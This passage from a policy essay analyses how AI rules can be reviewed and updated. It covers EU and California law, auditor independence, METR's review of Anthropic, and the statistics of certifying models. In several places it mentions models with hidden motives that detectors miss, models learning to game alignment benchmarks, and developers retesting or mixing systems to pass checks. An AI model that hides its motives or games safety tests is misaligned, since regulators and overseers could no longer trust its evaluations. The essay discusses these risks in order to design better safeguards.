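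Under all eight laws, member states and national regulators can advise and complain, but only the European Commission can formally propose an amendment. This follows from the EU treaties, which give the Commission a near monopoly on proposing legislation, and it keeps the rules consistent across countries. It also means that a national authority that discovers a failing rule has to persuade a busy Commission to take it up.

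Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. Every four years, it must evaluate broader matters, such as transparency duties and enforcement. It must also propose amendments if necessary, taking account of technological developments and effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Office must develop a method for assessing risk levels to support these reviews.

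After its yearly review, the Commission can itself add a new high-risk use if it falls in an area the Act already names. To prohibit a practice, it has to propose a law and wait for Parliament and the Council. Even the fast-tracked Digital Omnibus took eight months, so the next review could easily begin before a law responding to the last one had passed.

The Act spreads some of the monitoring more widely. The AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, can recommend changes, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a general-purpose model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission still decides in both cases, but if it ignored a public warning, it would have to explain why.

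### California's yearly review and movable limits

California has considered letting officials update which AI models or developers a law covers. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a "covered model" by regulation every year from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and argued in his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Early drafts of the next bill, SB 53, let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to the California State Assembly (2025), legislators removed that power, along with independent audits, "to address opposition concerns".

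Only a duty to advise remains. By 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions, according to a California Legislature analysis. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the three terms under review as "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that any update needs the Legislature's approval. If the Legislature does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^26 operations.

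On 7 December 2026, 25 days before the first report was due, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 and strengthen much of the rest of SB 53 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). The timing suggests that the review clause did less to prompt the bill than the summer's incidents and a report on AI safety that the governor's administration published in November. A yearly recommendation may be more useful in a year when nothing else would put the definition on the agenda.

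SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would delegate much more power. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it the same day with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

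The bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety work and other uses, and independent evaluators would check the reports. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the office could also limit the deployment of frontier models and make companies do more research on risks. Before acting, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

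A quarterly review is much more frequent than any in the Clean Air Act. The interval matters a great deal for AI because, at the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency assumed earlier, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.6 in a quarter and 1,300 in four years. An office that adjusted a limit every quarter could keep up with that, but after four years without adjustment the limit would apply to a different generation of models from the one it was set for.

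When a rule caps the share of computing power a developer may use for self-improvement, the amount allowed grows with the developer's total, and even frequent reviews may not fix this. Under a 20% cap, a developer that triples its computing power can do three times as much of that work. To hold the amount steady, the office would have to cut the cap to under 7%. A developer could also raise its research allowance by buying computing power to serve more customers. Mowshowitz reports that one OpenAI employee who liked other parts of the bill had mixed feelings about caps of this kind.

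Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz changed position because of a higher estimate of the danger, since recursive self-improvement might now be less than a year away. The fear about officials still seems reasonable, because the emergency office would have to judge four times a year how much AI research is safe, and no agency has experience of that.

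### What legislators can delegate

People should be able to find out what the law requires of them, a principle that EU courts call legal certainty. A rule can change without breaching this principle if firms know who can change it, when, on what grounds and within what range. A lender can plan for a share that may change every January, but not for one that may change on any day for any reason.

The EU treaties also limit what legislators can delegate, so delegated powers are useful for updating a law's framework but almost useless if the framework itself is wrong. Legislators can let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold for general-purpose models but not the definition of an AI system. It also could not have used delegated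 powers to add the chapter on general-purpose models.

In the United States, Congress can give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The Supreme Court has applied this test generously. In 2001 it upheld the EPA's power to set air quality standards because Congress had told the agency to choose the level "requisite" to protect public health. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, 6–3, the communications regulator's power to set the charges that phone companies pay towards universal service. Congress had set no rate or maximum, but the Court found enough guidance in the requirement to raise what was "sufficient" for purposes the statute described. A power to move an AI threshold to cover models that pose catastrophic risk would probably pass the same test.

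*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended federal courts' 40-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the words mean, so an agency can no longer count on stretching an old phrase such as "frontier model" to cover a new kind of system. But the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check mainly that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A drafter who wants a movable threshold should therefore write that the agency may raise or lower it. The Court also expects clear authorisation for decisions of vast economic and political significance, so a power to halt training across an industry needs to be explicit.

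These federal doctrines don't govern a state agency acting under state law. California's courts ask whether the legislature settled the fundamental policy and gave adequate directions for carrying it out. SB 27's required findings may help it pass that test, though how fast AI should advance looks very much like a fundamental policy question.

### Capture, drift and changes in one direction

If officials can change a rule every quarter, companies will lobby over it every quarter. Developers hold most of the evidence, can afford to attend every meeting, and may later hire the officials they meet there. Independent checks on developers' reports help, as would a duty to publish the data and explain any decision to leave a rule unchanged. A scientific committee also helps, but politicians can replace its members. New administrations dismissed the Clean Air Act's committee in 2021 and 2025. Fixed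 terms would make members harder to dismiss.

Small changes to a rule can also add up to a large one. If a regulator may halve a threshold once a year, it can cut it to one thirty-second of the original in five years, a change legislators might never have approved in a single vote. The law should limit the total change as well as each step. Legislators can also keep a veto. Under the EU AI Act, either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, usually within three months. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't give one chamber such a veto, so to block a rule Congress has to pass a bill, which the president can veto.

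The opposite kind of drift happens when nobody changes a rule. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and others expect California's first decisions about whom the law covers and how much detail companies must report to shape the state's approach for years. Officials get used to early rules, and firms build systems around them.

Some powers to amend work in only one direction. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the compute thresholds but not lower them. The AI Act instead limits loosening, since the Commission can remove a high-risk use from the list only if this doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. A one-way power protects against a regulator that gives in to pressure, and makes sense if a mistake in the other direction would be irreversible. It is a bad choice for most rules that depend on a technical fix, because the fix may either mature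 or stop working.

A better protection is to let officials either loosen or tighten a rule, but to require more evidence for the riskier change. In the earlier lending example, wrongly ending the employees' reviews lost 40 a year and wrongly keeping them lost 20, so the regulator should end them only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the audits work. If wrongly lifting a safeguard would lose 2,000 and wrongly keeping it 20, the regulator should be more than 99% sure. The law could also let officials tighten a rule at once on weak evidence, provided the change lapses after six months unless they confirm it.

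### When monitoring has nothing to measure

Adaptive regulation works best when a fix is partly effective and officials can measure how effective it is. As the audits improve, officials can change the share of refusals that employees must re-examine, and they don't need a new law to do so. If the fix works fully and outsiders can verify it, the share falls to zero. If the fix fails, officials will see this in the monitoring and the duty to re-examine refusals will stay, though companies will ask for relief at every review.

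Review is much harder when a fix works but can't be verified. Monitoring gives reviewers no useful evidence, but they still have to make a decision, and after several reviews without any sign of harm they may relax the rule for that reason alone. A hidden motive that no tool can detect would produce the same record. The law should specify that an absence of incidents isn't enough to end a safeguard against a risk that officials can't observe.

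A fix can also fail between reviews. A detector that works on this year's models may miss deception in next year's, and with yearly reviews the failure would go unnoticed for six months on average, even if every review caught it. A drafter can deal with this by tying the review to the release of a model as well as to the calendar:

A duty is relaxed for a model only after an examiner has repeated the test on that model, and every new model is subject to the full duty until then.

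## Who decides that a safeguard works

Every conditional rule depends on somebody running that test and making the result official, whether that result ends a ban, renews an exemption or cuts the share of refusals that employees must re-examine. If a law doesn't name anyone, the job usually falls to the developer, who knows most about the model and gains most from a favourable result.

### Six candidates

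| Who decides | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Usually the best | Profits from a favourable finding | Days |
| A paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Uneven, since few people know the field | Wants the client to come back | Weeks or months |
| A standards body | Little to any particular model | Good, though companies lend much of it | Members' employers prefer easy standards | Years |
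| A government institute | Depends on its legal powers | Good if it can match industry pay | Ministers may press it either way | Weeks or months |
| A court | Can order disclosure | Relies on expert witnesses | Judges have no stake | Years, and only after someone sues |
| A scientific panel | Whatever officials or companies supply | Deep on narrow questions | Members protect their reputations, and some consult for industry | Months |

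A standards body writes tests but seldom applies them to a particular model, and a court mostly reviews others' findings. Legislators could therefore have a standards body or panel define the test, an examiner run it, and a regulator decide whether the result is good enough. But a delay by any one of them holds up the whole process, as the EU found when its standards bodies missed their deadlines.

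The candidates also draw on the same small group of experts. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, lists its contributors' later jobs: one writer has joined Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this shows bias, but a legislator who excludes everyone with industry ties may have few qualified examiners left.

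### What METR could see

Developers still make most findings about advanced models, and outsiders have only begun to check them. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report about AI speeding up AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing.

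Anthropic then let METR look much more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data about training.

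METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions targeted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered.

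Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged this but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. But that study was about AI agents going rogue inside the companies, and its evidence was probably less useful to a competitor.

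Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. That reason justifies keeping the evidence from the public and rivals, but not from a regulator. A statute could let the developer redact the published report while giving officials the full version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress demand the full report from Anthropic.

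Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. But in its November assessment, published after Gyges wrote this, METR reached less comfortable conclusions than Anthropic had, which is some evidence of independence. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

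### Who picks the auditor and who pays

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

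California's two new auditor laws, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, adopt only part of this. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents one of them, SB 813, as the first framework of its kind in the United States. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The company under assessment may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending a verifier for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

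Developers can still choose their own verifier, and SB 813 doesn't require them to undergo an audit at all. They have some reason to get one, since a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm must treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive. That seems about right, because a developer could buy immunity from a lenient verifier if an audit settled the case, and few developers would pay for an audit that had no weight in court.

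The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bans unregistered auditors from then on. Legislators appear to have softened its rules on independence. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only the period of the audit, so auditors could apparently apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

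The laws also define a "covered AI audit" narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows its safety framework without finding out whether the safeguards in it work. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission on AI standards and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard". Neither provision is in the final law.

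Other audits will start before California has its registry. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028. In September 2026 AI companies signed an accord with the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in early December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, although minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links this pledge to the company's work with METR and adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

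The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because AI standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the bills. A trade association has reasons to prefer fewer audits, but Cotra, who works at METR and writes from a different position, makes a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit safety before anyone has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark has learned to game it.

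Cotra is right about hidden motives, but an auditor can already establish many narrower facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described or kept a monitor switched on. The Carnegie report takes a similarly practical approach, in which companies would design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies would verify their claims. It also recommends that California strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

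### When an honest test is wrong

An independent examiner with full access will still make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for an official test, and 300 of them are unsafe. The test passes 10% of unsafe models and fails 5% of safe ones. It therefore passes 30 unsafe models and 665 safe ones, so about 4% of the models that pass are unsafe.

Now suppose a developer may try up to five times and stop at the first pass. If the results are independent, an unsafe model has about a 41% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9^5). About 123 unsafe models pass, along with nearly all 700 safe ones, and the unsafe share of passing models rises to about 15%. A developer could get the same advantage by hiring five auditors and showing the regulator only the favourable report.

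Repeated tests of one model are rarely fully independent. A test that misses a hidden motive once will probably miss it again, so the real figure would be between 4% and 15%. Developers may also change the model between attempts, which could remove the danger or just teach the model to pass.

A regulator who knows about earlier failures can interpret a pass very differently. If test results are independent, about 45% of the models that fail once and then pass are unsafe (27 unsafe and about 33 safe). Among models that fail twice before passing, about 94% are unsafe. All of these models would have the same certificate as a model that passed the first time.

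Banning retests would be harsh, because 35 safe models fail through bad luck. The law could instead give a failed model one more chance and require it to pass two new tests in a row. About 99.5% of safe models would eventually pass, and the unsafe share would stay at about 4.5%. Developers should also have to register each test before it starts, as drug companies register clinical trials. Otherwise they could abandon a test that was going badly without reporting it.

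### What a regulator can enforce from samples

The choice of measure matters as much as the number of attempts. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who sees only a sample of a system's results and wants to discourage every non-compliant provider from entering the market without discouraging any compliant one. The paper proves that this is possible only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex, so any random mix of non-compliant systems must also count as non-compliant.

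Many fairness rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a hiring system must judge more than 75% of men and more than 75% of women correctly. One system judges 95% of men and 60% of women correctly, and another has the reverse rates, so both fail. If the vendor sends each applicant to one of the two with equal probability, the combination judges 77.5% of each group correctly on average and passes, although the vendor has improved neither system.

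Every applicant still faces a system that would fail on its own, and two equally qualified women may get different answers because of a coin toss. This is true even if the combination serves men and women equally well on average, as the vendor could argue.

The regulator can't reject the combination from its results, because an honest system that gets 77.5% of each group right produces the same results. To exclude every possible mix, the regulator would have to require an average above 87.5% across the two groups. That would also exclude an honest system that scored 85% on both.

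A rule based on averages doesn't have this weakness. If the law requires 80% accuracy with men and women weighted equally, a mix of two systems below 80% will also be below 80%. But a system that is right about 95% of men and only 70% of women would pass, with an average of 82.5%, so this rule is easier to enforce but gives less protection to the group that needs it. Checklists are also usually open to mixing, because a system that fails only on accuracy and another that fails only on privacy may pass both items when combined.

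Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator can't look inside the system. An inspector who could see how the vendor routes applicants would spot the mix at once, so the power to inspect can be more useful than a larger sample. Without that power, a drafter who wants to protect each group separately must either allow some gaming or exclude some honest firms.

The same work relates a test's accuracy to the price of taking it. If applying costs C and approval is worth at most R, a non-compliant provider has no financial reason to apply when its chance of passing is no higher than C/R. A test that passes 10% of unsafe models therefore deters their developers only if applying costs at least a tenth of what approval is worth. That is $100,000 for a hiring tool worth $1 million and $100 million for a model worth $1 billion. The larger fee would shut out small developers, so the regulator would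 need a much more accurate test instead. Charging the fee for each attempt would keep retries from becoming profitable, but no fee deters a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle the question, the burden of proof decides the outcome. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that it seemed plausible the speedup did exceed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

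Suppose a statute had attached a duty to that threshold. If the regulator had to prove that Anthropic had crossed it, a finding of "plausible" would not be enough to trigger the duty. If Anthropic instead had to prove that it had not crossed the threshold, the duty would probably apply. Anthropic and METR had looked at much the same evidence and disagreed only slightly about the number.

A developer that wants to drop a safeguard should normally carry the burden of proof, because it holds the evidence and can run more tests. The developer should often carry it when a regulator wants to impose a duty too, since officials may be unable to prove anything without the developer's data. A law could let officials presume that a developer has crossed a threshold if it withholds the relevant records.

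The usual standard in civil courts, "more likely than not", is a poor guide to how sure officials should be. In the testing example, 70% of the models are safe before anyone tests them, so an official could approve an untested model under that standard. The law should require evidence about the particular model, and more evidence where a mistake would do more damage.

Passing one test raises the chance that a model is safe to about 96%. That is above the two-thirds needed to end the lending reviews in the earlier example, but below the 99% needed where wrongly lifting a safeguard does a hundred times as much damage as wrongly keeping it. Passing a second, independent test would raise the chance to about 99.5%. The second test should use a different method, since repeating the first would miss the same problems.

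These percentages depend on knowing how many submitted models are unsafe and how often the test is wrong. A regulator can estimate the error rates by testing models with planted flaws, though real flaws may be harder to find. Nobody knows how many real models have hidden motives. An official who has to answer yes or no will be tempted to treat a clean test as proof of safety, so the law should also allow the answer "not shown" and keep the safeguard in place when that is the answer.

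### Taking a finding back

New evidence can undo a finding quickly. Suppose a model passes the test once but is later involved in a type of incident that is ten times as common with unsafe models as with safe ones. The chance that the model is unsafe rises from about 4% to 31%, roughly what it was before the test. The regulator should then be able to suspend the finding at once and make the developer prove its case again. Makena stayed on sale for 30 months while its manufacturer contested the drug's withdrawal. Suspending a finding needn't take the model off the market if the earlier safeguard can be restored, so businesses that rely on the model could often keep using it.

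SB 813 lists reasons for suspending a verifier but doesn't settle what happens to the audits it has already completed. If the verifier lied about its qualifications or hid a conflict of interest, someone else should probably repeat those audits.

A statute could combine these points:

"Before the regulator may find that a safeguard works, the developer must prove it through two tests of different kinds, run by examiners the regulator assigns. The developer must disclose every earlier test of the model and give the examiners and the regulator all relevant records. The regulator may suspend the finding after a serious incident, and the duty that applied before the finding then applies until the model passes again."

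Developers would need some protection in return, because an examiner could work slowly or leak trade secrets. The law could set a deadline for the examiner's report and penalties for leaks. If the examiner missed the deadline, the developer should get a new examiner rather than automatic approval, which would give developers a reason to slow the tests down.
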